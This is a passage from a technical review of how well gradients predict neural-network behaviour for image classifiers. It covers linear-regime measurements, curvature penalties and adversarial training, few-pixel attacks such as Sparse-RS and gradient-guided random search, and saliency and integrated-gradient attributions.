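| SigLIP 2 | images with text | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.0066 or less |

For every encoder except DINOv2, the median departure scale along random directions is smaller than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits, which is about 0.29 gray levels. The range is short for smooth perturbations as well as fine-grained noise. The smooth ones gave medians between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels in the three encoders trained on labels. Images with more fine texture tended to have longer linear regimes.

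These figures do not set the same limit on changes to a single pixel. Across the 150,528 values of a photograph, a root-mean-square change of 0.15 gray levels has a Euclidean length of 0.23, the same as changing one value by 58 gray levels. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test single-pixel changes, so how far the predictions hold for them remains open.

The most sensitive direction is the one along which the derivatives predict the largest movement of the embedding, about 130 to 220 times as far as along a random direction. In the measurements, the prediction failed soonest along this direction, because the response starts steeply but soon flattens. At 1.17 gray levels, the median squared movement was at most 3.2% of the prediction, or about 18% of the predicted length. If a single curvature limit applied to all directions, the prediction would instead hold farthest where the slope is steepest.

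Along random directions, the embedding at first moved farther than predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted movement peaked at 1.3 in ResNet-50, the lowest of the encoders, and at 8.0 in CLIP, the highest. Depending on the encoder, the peak came at a perturbation of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, and the ratio dropped below 1 at 4 to 20 gray levels. In the four encoders examined more closely, the embedding's speed was still above its starting value when the ratio fell below 1. The embedding kept changing direction, so its net displacement was less than the distance it travelled.

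A derivative of zero shows only that the first tiny change in a direction has no effect, and larger changes in that direction can still matter. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 values, so the derivatives predict no movement along at least 98.6% of the dimensions of input space. In most images, however, once perturbations along such directions reached about one gray level, they moved the embedding as far as the derivatives predicted for a typical random direction.

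Training shortens the linear regime in some designs. With random initial weights, the median departure scale was 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T. After training, it was 0.12 to 0.16. The proofs that one gradient step fools a random network rely on the gradient hardly changing over the step, so these results are a reason not to extend those proofs to trained networks. The effect may depend on the task and the design. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in small digit classifiers, training kept the linear regime short along the most sensitive directions but lengthened it along the least sensitive ones, from at most 0.4 to about 1.2 in Euclidean distance.

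All these measurements concern embeddings or other internal features. A logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's values plus a constant, and parts of the error in the predicted embedding can cancel in that sum or have no effect on it. The first-order prediction of a logit may therefore hold to a greater or smaller distance from the image than the prediction of the whole embedding.

### Two methods at their own step sizes

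Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested two published methods on four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, an older version of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16. They still measured departure scales on the embedding, but these tests also show what happened to the classifiers' scores and labels.

ODIN detects images unlike those a classifier learned from. It moves every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels according to the sign of a gradient, then scores the image by its highest softmax probability at a temperature of 1,000. The median departure scale along this direction was only 0.015 to 0.13 gray levels, and the step was longer than the departure scale for at least 93% of images. The logarithm of the probability still changed in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of them, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. This shortfall comes from the encoder rather than the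 softmax, because at such a high temperature the score is almost a linear function of the logits.

DeepFool needs an accurate step size as well as the right direction. Its first step goes 2% beyond the estimated boundary, so it would always change the label if the classifier were linear. In the tests, the first step changed the label for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier. The logit difference moved by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. Because the step overshoots by only 2%, even 94% of the predicted change is too little to reach the boundary.

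The departure scale helps explain which steps changed the label. Steps no longer than this scale did so for 57% to 90% of images, while longer steps did so for 0.2% to 6.0% of images with three of the classifiers and 25.5% with ConvNeXt-T. DeepFool corrects for the error by recomputing the gradient. The median number of steps rose from one, where the first step stayed within the departure scale, to three or four, where the first step was more than ten times as long as the scale. The median final perturbation was within 0.6% of the shortest perturbation in the same direction that changed the label.

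### Why gradient size can still track vulnerability

In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, average gradient size predicted how easily attacks fooled a network, even though the attacks could change each pixel by 1.3 gray levels, several times the departure scale of most encoders above. Both findings can hold because comparing networks requires less accuracy than predicting the size of an effect.

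Suppose the true effect of a step is always between 31% and 64% of the prediction, the range of ODIN's medians. Then the larger of two predictions corresponds to the larger effect whenever the predictions differ by more than a factor of 2.1. The gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks can differ by a factor of 100, so even much larger errors would not change their order. An error by the same factor in every network doesn't change the order either, so the twofold error in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks for enlarged images would not affect their ranking if it was similar for all of them.

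This argument supports comparisons between networks with very different gradients. It is much weaker for comparing two pixels in the same image whose derivatives differ by a few percent. The ranking rule guarantees the order of such pixels only for very small changes, and a ranking of whole networks provides no evidence about that order.

The experiments also differ in ways that may matter. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used much smaller networks, many of them trained to have small gradients, and measured the loss instead of an embedding. Their attack, PGD, did not need the first gradient to stay accurate over the whole distance.

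### Penalties on curvature

If curvature makes the gradient unreliable, one might expect it to protect a network by misleading attackers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that it does the reverse. For a loss with gradient $g$ that must rise by $c$ before the label changes, and whose greatest curvature is $\nu$, they showed that the shortest label-changing perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

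provided that a quadratic function describes the loss well. The two sides are equal when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With $\|g\|$ = 1 and $c$ = 1, the distance is 1 if there is no curvature, 0.5 if $\nu$ = 4 and 0.33 if $\nu$ = 12. The loss bends upward, so it reaches the threshold sooner than its initial slope suggests.

To see whether robust networks have low curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 some further training on DeepFool's adversarial examples. The curvature of the loss fell sharply. They then attacked both versions, with a limit of four gray levels per pixel value:

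| Accuracy under attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, recomputing the gradient made the attack far stronger. After the training, the network was harder to fool, and an attack using only the first gradient caused almost as many errors as one that recomputed it.

CURE, a training method, tests whether low curvature causes robustness by penalising the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. With perturbations limited to eight gray levels, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Reducing curvature thus gave most of the benefit of adversarial training, though the penalty may also have reduced the gradient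 itself. Part of the loss's curvature also comes from softmax, so a less confident network can have a flatter loss even if its logits are no closer to linear.

These results and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear can both be true, because vulnerability depends on slope as well as curvature. A linear function is easy to fool only if it is steep. Reducing curvature keeps the loss from growing steeper away from the image, but small changes can still add up if the slope at the image is large.

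Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used a measure that needs no curvature limit. They search the whole budget for the perturbation with the largest first-order error:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) - g \cdot \delta\big|$$

If $\gamma$ is the largest error in the gradient's prediction within the allowed changes to the image, the loss can change by no more than the size of the predicted change plus $\gamma$. The estimate of $\gamma$ uses 50 gradient steps and may miss the true maximum. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight gray levels, the estimate was about 10 for networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps and about 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Under a strong attack, the first group had a robust accuracy of 0.0% and the second about 46%.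 *SORA* (2026) explains a related failure of single-step training, in which the loss starts to fall partway along the gradient step. The slope must change sign for this to happen, which requires strong curvature.

Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on both $\gamma$ and the predicted change. On ImageNet, their network kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks limited to four gray levels, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. At 16 gray levels, both methods kept only about 6% accuracy. Later networks, including the gradient-penalised Swin Transformer, have done better at four gray levels, but the 2019 results showed that penalising first-order error could compete with adversarial training.

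*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) presents a method that uses the activation regions of ReLU networks to identify a region around each image where the derivatives provably stay the same. Training then enlarges that region.

### Adversarial training, slope and the linear regime

Adversarial training reduces the slope but does not necessarily extend the range over which predictions hold. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The median departure scale was 0.23 gray levels without adversarial training and stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 at every perturbation limit. However, the average squared movement that the derivatives predicted fell by a factor of about 1,700, which corresponds to a factor of about 41 in length.

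For perturbations with a limit on each pixel, the linear regime grew at moderate budgets. ResNet-50's median rose from 0.23 gray levels to 0.46 at a budget of one gray level and 0.38 at four, but fell to 0.09 at eight. At a budget of four, ConvNeXt-T's median rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and ViT-S/16's from 0.23 to 0.77. All of these medians are below one gray level and far smaller than most of the changes the networks had learned to resist.

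This is consistent with the findings of Moosavi-Dezfooli and Qin that adversarial training makes the loss more linear, because they measured curvature and absolute error in the loss, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measured error in the embedding relative to the prediction. In the first bound of this section, the relative error is at most $Lt/(2a)$. If training divides both the curvature and the slope by 40, the absolute error also falls by a factor of 40, but the relative error and the departure scale stay the same.

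A small gradient at the image is therefore poor evidence about larger changes. In the ResNet-50 trained with the largest Euclidean budget, the median size ratio reached 658 at a perturbation of 37 gray levels, which means the embedding moved about 26 times as far as the derivatives predicted. The ratio was this large partly because the predicted movement had become so small.

### Gradients at neighbouring images

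Comparing gradients at nearby images directly checks curvature. If the gradient has length $G$ and changes by at most $Lt$ over a distance $t$, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new gradients satisfies $\sin\theta \le Lt/G$ when $Lt < G$. With $G = 3$, $L = 50$ and $t = 0.04$, the gradient can turn by up to 42 degrees.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) links this consistency to the success of attacks that compute an adversarial example on one network and use it on another. Such attacks often resize the image at random before computing each gradient, which averages out some of the gradient's noise. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, random resizing raised the average success rate against four other ImageNet classifiers from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained source, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts the gradient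 in both cases but reduces noise only for the ordinary network, because the adversarially trained network's gradients are already consistent. They call this a possible mechanism because other explanations would also fit much of their evidence.

They also used the consistency of gradients near the original image to predict whether resizing would help. The predictions, fixed in advance, were correct for seven ImageNet networks they had not used before. On CIFAR-100 the predictions were correct for only three of seven networks, although resizing made little difference there.

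Robust networks do not always have steady gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained networks at the first step of a PGD attack. The average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.76 in the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.20, an angle of nearly 80 degrees, in the one trained with a budget of 0.2. An unsteady gradient therefore suggests that predictions made from one image may be unreliable, but it does not by itself show whether a network is easy or hard to fool.

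Steadier gradients also matter to people who use them as explanations, because a saliency map is hard to interpret if an invisible change to the image can alter it completely. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report that explicit curvature penalties make training take about four times as much computation. They propose a larger learning rate instead, and prove that it lowers the greatest input curvature on average under idealised conditions, including a smooth loss and training that is close to convergence. In their experiments with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, the larger learning rate made gradient maps harder to manipulate with almost no extra computation.

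## When a few pixels are changed by a large amount

An L0 budget limits how many pixels can change, but not how much each one can change. If the budget falls from 50 pixels to one, that pixel can still go from black to white. Tightening an L0 budget therefore doesn't make the first-order prediction more accurate, whereas tightening a limit on the largest pixel change does.

The error in the predicted effect is at most $Lt^2/2$. For a gray pixel with a derivative of 3 and a curvature limit of 50, crossing the whole range ($t = 1$) has a predicted effect of 3, but the error can be as large as 25. In a colour image, each of a pixel's three values can move by up to 1, so the squared length of the change can reach 3. The bound becomes $3\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the pixel's derivatives change as its colour changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) points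 out that this bound guarantees a lower margin only when the predicted fall exceeds $3\lambda/2$. For two pixels with the same $\lambda$, it guarantees their order only when the predicted falls differ by more than $3\lambda$. These are worst cases, so the gradient may still be informative, but measurements are needed to find out.

The attacker also has to choose which pixels to change. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than $10^{170}$ sets of 50 pixels. The attacker can't move gradually from one set to another, because an image halfway between them can have up to 100 changed pixels.

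### From saliency maps to random search

The 2015 saliency map attack (JSMA) uses derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, to choose which pixels to change by a large amount. Papernot and colleagues set each chosen pixel to full intensity because smaller increases meant changing more pixels. The attack never restores a pixel that turns out to be a poor choice.

Later attacks did not use the gradient. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes a search that started with a random tenth of an image's pixels, changed each one strongly and recorded the new probability of the correct class. It kept the most damaging pixels and then tested others close to them. On ImageNet, it changed about 0.5% of the pixels on average. The tenth of pixels with the largest derivatives contained about 23% of the pixels it chose,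 compared with the 10% expected by chance. The gradient at the original image was therefore informative about large changes, but about three quarters of the chosen pixels were outside that tenth. The overlap between sensitive pixels and the best targets could be higher, because a search that starts at random and stays nearby can miss good pixels.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. They used differential evolution with 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour. The method combines these to make 400 new candidates, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it does better. The attack fooled three networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images, and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on 16.04% of images.

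The CornerSearch attack, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), measures the effects of pixel changes directly instead of predicting them from a gradient. It sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1, and ranks these changes by their effect on the logits. It then tests random combinations of changes, favouring those near the top of the ranking. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the ranking alone takes about 400,000 runs of the classifier.

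Random search needed much less computation. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with a random set of pixels in random extreme colours. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap only if the loss it is minimising, such as the margin, falls. With 50 pixels and at most 10,000 runs of the classifier per image, it raised the error of two ImageNet classifiers to 98.2% and 95.8%. A version of PGD that takes gradient steps and keeps only the permitted number of pixels reached 87.0% and 81.2%. A version of JSMA reached 42.6% and 39.6%, and it did slightly better with a gradient estimated from the classifier's outputs than with the exact one. Croce and colleagues attribute the failures of gradient methods to the discrete choice of pixels, which continuous optimisation handles badly.

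*FocusBranch* (2026), a method for verifying robustness to few-pixel changes, describes most few-pixel attacks as either local searches or continuous approximations combined with gradient descent. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) is a strong example of the continuous approach. It gives each pixel a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no choice, and takes gradient steps on both the scores and the colours. It keeps the result of every step, whether or not the step helped. The usual benchmark, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of this attack with Sparse-RS and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

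Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that a single gradient step tends to pick the wrong pixels. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from Sparse-PGD and then let an attacker change 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% for a network trained on 20-step attacks and 0.0% for one trained on one-step attacks. They also tested the second network on the one-step attack's changes at reduced and full size. Accuracy was 77.5% on unaltered images, 69.1% at a fifth of the full change and 90.4% at the full change. Moving in the direction given by the gradient therefore lowered accuracy when the change was small but raised it when the change was large. The network had trained on full-size changes of this kind, so an ordinary network might not show this reversal.

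### How well the gradient predicts full-range changes

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how reliable the gradient is during a few-pixel attack. It tests 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers: one trained ordinarily, nine robust models from RobustBench, and two trained against Sparse-PGD. It also tests five ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-50, three robust convolutional models, and one robust transformer.

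They ran a search that swaps changed pixels for unchanged ones and keeps only swaps that lower the margin. They paused it just before steps 100 and 1,000 and examined 64 images per model on which the search had not yet fooled the model. For each unchanged pixel, they used the gradient to estimate which extreme colour would be most damaging and predicted the effect of moving the pixel to it. To get the prediction, they multiplied the size of the derivative for each of the pixel's three values by how far that value could move, then added the results. They then made the change and measured the margin. They did the same for restoring each changed pixel to its original colour.

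Just before step 1,000, the correlations between predicted and true effects were:

| Models | Size of effect, changing a pixel | Ranking of pixels to change | Ranking of pixels to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
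| ImageNet, four robust | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

Even with a correlation of 0.28, the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. On ImageNet, they are nearly useless for choosing new pixels, and on the ordinary ResNet-50 they are slightly misleading.

The largest predictions can be the most misleading. On two robust ImageNet models, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted effects, about 50 per image, should have lowered the margin by an average of 0.074 and 0.079. Instead, it raised the margin by 0.020 and 0.053. Changing low-ranked pixels also raised the margin, but only by 0.003 and 0.006. The researchers conclude that the margin responds least linearly to the pixels with the largest gradients. Szymkowiak and colleagues found something similar for changes to whole images,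 where the prediction failed soonest along the most sensitive direction.

On two robust CIFAR-10 models, changing the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels did lower the margin, by 0.072 and 0.110, and lowered it more than changing low-ranked pixels did. But these drops were only 16% and 20% of the predicted size.

The derivatives are more useful for choosing a pixel's new colour than for choosing which pixel to change. The colour depends on the signs of three derivatives at one pixel, while choosing the pixel requires comparing the sizes of thousands of uncertain predictions. The signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. When the researchers chose pixels at random, swaps on the robust CIFAR-10 models were 1.3 to 3.0 times as likely to lower the margin with colours set by the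 signs as with random colours. On ImageNet, the gain was only 6% to 22%, and on the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, the signs did worse than random colours.

The gradient is much better at identifying which changed pixels an attacker can restore without losing much margin, at least on ImageNet. On the four robust ImageNet models, an attacker who closely followed the gradient's ranking when choosing pixels to restore lost 35% to 37% less margin than one who chose at random. The curvature bound doesn't explain this advantage, since restoring a pixel moves it as far as changing it did.

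All these correlations come from midway through a search. By step 1,000, the search has already made many of the easy improvements, and only images on which it has not yet succeeded remain. The gradient was a better guide earlier. Before step 100, swaps guided by the gradient lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random swaps on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models. Before step 1,000, the ratio was 2.1 to 4.6. On the three robust convolutional ImageNet models, the ratio fell from between 1.2 and 2.2 to between 0.5 and 0.8, so guided swaps came to lower the margin less often than random ones. We can therefore learn little from the table about how well the gradient at an unaltered image predicts the effect of the first few changes.

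### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

The researchers used these measurements to design an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It starts with a random set of pixels and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. Draw some unchanged pixels to change and the same number of changed pixels to restore, favouring those with the best predicted effects.
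3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour given by the signs of its derivatives.
4. Run the classifier on the result, and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
5. After a rejected swap, leave the pixels just tried out of the next draws until a swap succeeds or too few pixels remain.

The number of pixels swapped at once starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks as the search goes on. How closely the draw follows a ranking depends on a temperature $T$. GRS standardises the predictions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and draws a pixel with a score of $z$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z/T)$. For pixels to restore, $T$ is 1, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to change, where the ranking is less reliable, $T$ is 4 and the factor is only 1.6. Following that ranking more closely weakened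 the attack. On the ImageNet images used for tuning, lowering $T$ from 4 to 1 for pixels to change raised robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% for one model and from 7.8% to 11.0% for another.

Checking each move against the true margin had the largest effect of any part of the design. The researchers removed this check in one test and all use of the gradient in another. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 steps, with 5 pixels for the ordinary model and 20 for the others, was:

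| Training of the attacked model | GRS | No gradient, moves checked | Gradient, every move accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0% | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ (PreAct ResNet-18) | 4.6% | 7.5% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial, L∞ (ResNet-18) | 5.0% | 10.1% | 25.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 (ResNet-18) | 6.4% | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| Adversarial, few-pixel | 58.0% | 61.8% | 87.2% |

Doing without the gradient left robust accuracy 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points higher, and accepting every move left it 11.5 to 29.2 points higher. On ImageNet, accepting every move raised it by 9.1 to 24.0 points. (The test without the gradient started from an earlier version of GRS, which was equally strong on CIFAR-10.)

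The reason is that mistakes accumulate unless the attack rejects them. Rejecting a bad proposal wastes one run of the classifier, but accepting it means that every later step starts from a worse position. The researchers give an example with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, where the attack succeeds once its 20 changed pixels include 10 helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every move, each set it tries has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of success. If it makes random single swaps and keeps only the improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average. The example assumes that all helpful pixels lower the margin by the same amount and that their effects add up. Additivity, at least, is realistic for single swaps, since in the tested models the effect of a swap had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of changing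 one pixel and restoring the other.

*Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) describes an earlier statistical method that, like GRS, uses the gradient to propose changes and a separate test to check them. The method samples from distributions over discrete variables, using the gradient to propose which variable to change and a Metropolis–Hastings test to accept or reject the change. The test compares actual probabilities, as GRS compares actual margins. Unlike GRS, it sometimes accepts a change for the worse, because a sampler must also visit less likely states.

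GRS does well both where Sparse-PGD is strong and where Sparse-RS is strong. On the robust ImageNet transformer, with 50 pixels changed, robust accuracy was 30.5% under the better version of Sparse-PGD, 40.3% under Sparse-RS and 26.4% under GRS. On one of the CIFAR-10 models trained against Sparse-PGD, the figures were 80.5%, 61.4% and 58.0%. Across 18 combinations of model and budget, GRS was significantly stronger than the whole sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in eight, significantly weaker in one and about equal in nine. It also needed less than half the ensemble's maximum computation.

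One result on that CIFAR-10 model remains unexplained. GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 percentage points, even though the gradient's rankings were negatively correlated with the true effects and choosing colours by its signs worked no better than chance. Replacing the gradient-guided choices with random ones made GRS weaker. Measurements of single moves therefore don't capture some of what the gradient contributes over a whole search.

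### Choosing every pixel from the original image

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks all the pixels once, by the gradient at the original image. It then goes through them in that order, tries eight extreme changes to each, and keeps those that lower the margin. Like GRS, it checks its changes against the true output, but it never revises the ranking. The gradient can come from the attacked model or from a substitute. In the paper's experiments, an order taken from an adversarially trained substitute worked better than a random order.

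*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests GreedyPixel when it can change only its top-ranked pixels, up to the budget. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, this attack left a robust accuracy of 48% to 69%, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with 50 pixels, it left 42.2%, compared with 3.3% for GRS and 5.3% for Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient but can replace any pixel. The 50 top-ranked pixels were a poor choice, and finding good colours for them could not make up for that.

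The comparison puts GreedyPixel at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues designed it mainly for other budgets and it can normally change pixels anywhere in the image. But the comparison is a fairly direct test of using a single gradient map to choose all the pixels for a large change. Choosing pixels at random first and letting the attack revise that choice worked much better.

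## Sensitive pixels and important pixels

Derivatives at the current image don't give enough information to an attacker who changes pixels by large amounts, or to anyone who reads a gradient map as an explanation. A derivative measures a pixel's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly from its current value. An explanation is usually about importance, which is how much the pixel contributes to the prediction compared with a stated baseline, such as a black pixel in the same place.

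Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ its derivative is correctly zero, since changing $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. But moving $x$ from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input accounts for the whole output even though a map of derivatives would give it a score of zero.

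An output can also be sensitive to an input that isn't important. If the output is $x$, and $x$ is 0, the derivative is 1, so a small change in $x$ changes the output. But $x$ contributes nothing compared with a baseline of 0.

### Saturation in an image classifier

The output of $f$ is saturated at $x = 2$, meaning it has flattened out around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for the same effect in GoogLeNet. They scored each pixel by adding up the absolute derivatives of the top class's probability over the three colour channels. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the high-scoring pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of the picture there, the probability rose to 0.9966, so the prediction clearly did not depend on those pixels. The derivatives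 could still be a good guide to the effect of small changes, because blacking out a whole region is a large change.

To see how common saturation was, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and multiplied all the pixel values by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class flattened out for every photograph, and for most of them it was already flat at a fifth of the original brightness. Softmax explains only part of this, because the logits and the outputs of intermediate layers flattened too, and the effect appeared even when the final probability was well below 1. They suggested that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well and the image is far from the decision boundary.

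The pixel ranking also changed with brightness. In dark versions of the camera picture, the gradients were large and the largest were on the camera. As the picture brightened, the region above the camera rose in the ranking while the average gradient fell almost to zero. The map at full brightness therefore ranks pixels by their effect on the last, tiny rise in probability.

### Integrated gradients

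If the gradient at the image misses most of the rise, one can add up the gradients along the way. Let $F$ be the output, $x$ the image and $b$ the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $b + \alpha(x - b)$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

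Integrating both sides gives

$$F(x) - F(b) = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\, d\alpha}_{\text{integrated gradient of pixel } i}$$

Each pixel's score is its distance from the baseline times its average derivative along the path, and the scores add up exactly to the change in output. For the function $f$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate this average using the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that with a black baseline and the image itself as the only point, the method reduces to multiplying each derivative by the pixel value.

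Integrated gradients therefore measure how much each pixel contributes to the difference in output between the baseline and the image when all the pixels change together. The result depends on what the baseline represents. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition because it gives a class score close to zero and can represent missing information. But pixels that are black in the photograph then always receive an attribution of zero, so, as *SmoothGrad* points out, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

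The straight path is also a choice, and so is moving all the pixels at once. The table compares the derivatives and the integrated gradients with the effect of removing one input at a time, always with a baseline of 0:

| Function | Input | Derivatives | Integrated gradients | Change in output when one input alone goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
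| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1 for either |
| $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | +1 for either |

For the minimum, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, although removing $x_2$ would change the output just as much. An older method from economics averages over every order in which the inputs could switch on one by one, and it gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. The squared difference comes from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025). The function's two inputs are equal all along the path, so both derivatives stay at zero, yet removing either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

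Integrated gradients are also partly affected by saturation. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total rise. Averaged over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, this point came 28% of the way along the path for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. The rest of the path, the saturated part, added only a tenth of the rise because its large positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum, but those scores had 1.7 to 2.5 times the Euclidean length of the scores from the earlier part. For Inception-v3, the complete map was more similar to the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the earlier part (0.63). Leaving out the saturated part gave maps that did better in pixel-deletion tests and changed less when the researchers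 altered the image slightly.

In these measurements, the logit hardly changed over the later part of the path from the baseline to the image, but the size of its gradient stayed well above zero. The logit was flat along the path because the gradient was nearly at right angles to it. It could still be steep in other directions, so a classifier can be saturated in this sense and yet easy to fool with a small change.

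*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) weights each gradient on the path by $dF/d\alpha$, so gradients count for little where the output barely changes. The resulting maps beat ordinary integrated gradients on three ImageNet models in tests that delete or restore pixels in order of score. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. For $f$, the weighted score is 2.

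### Deleting pixels

The usual way to test an importance map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the top 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the image, in steps of 100. Averaged over 150 images, the score fell further when integrated gradients chose the pixels than when the gradient at the image did. They also measured how much of each map fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects. This share was larger for integrated gradients than for the gradient in 82 of 100 images, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points. Neither test is conclusive, because the score may fall just because the classifier wasn't trained on images full of black dots, and a classifier can legitimately use the background.

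The outcome also depends on the test's settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the deleted patches, the value that replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

Deletion is a poor test of sensitivity because it makes large changes, so a gradient map can fail the test and still be right about small ones. If deleting a tenth of the pixels changes each by 50 gray levels, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is about 16 gray levels. That is roughly 50 to 300 times the median distance at which first-order predictions failed along random directions in the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured.

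### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar pictures. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

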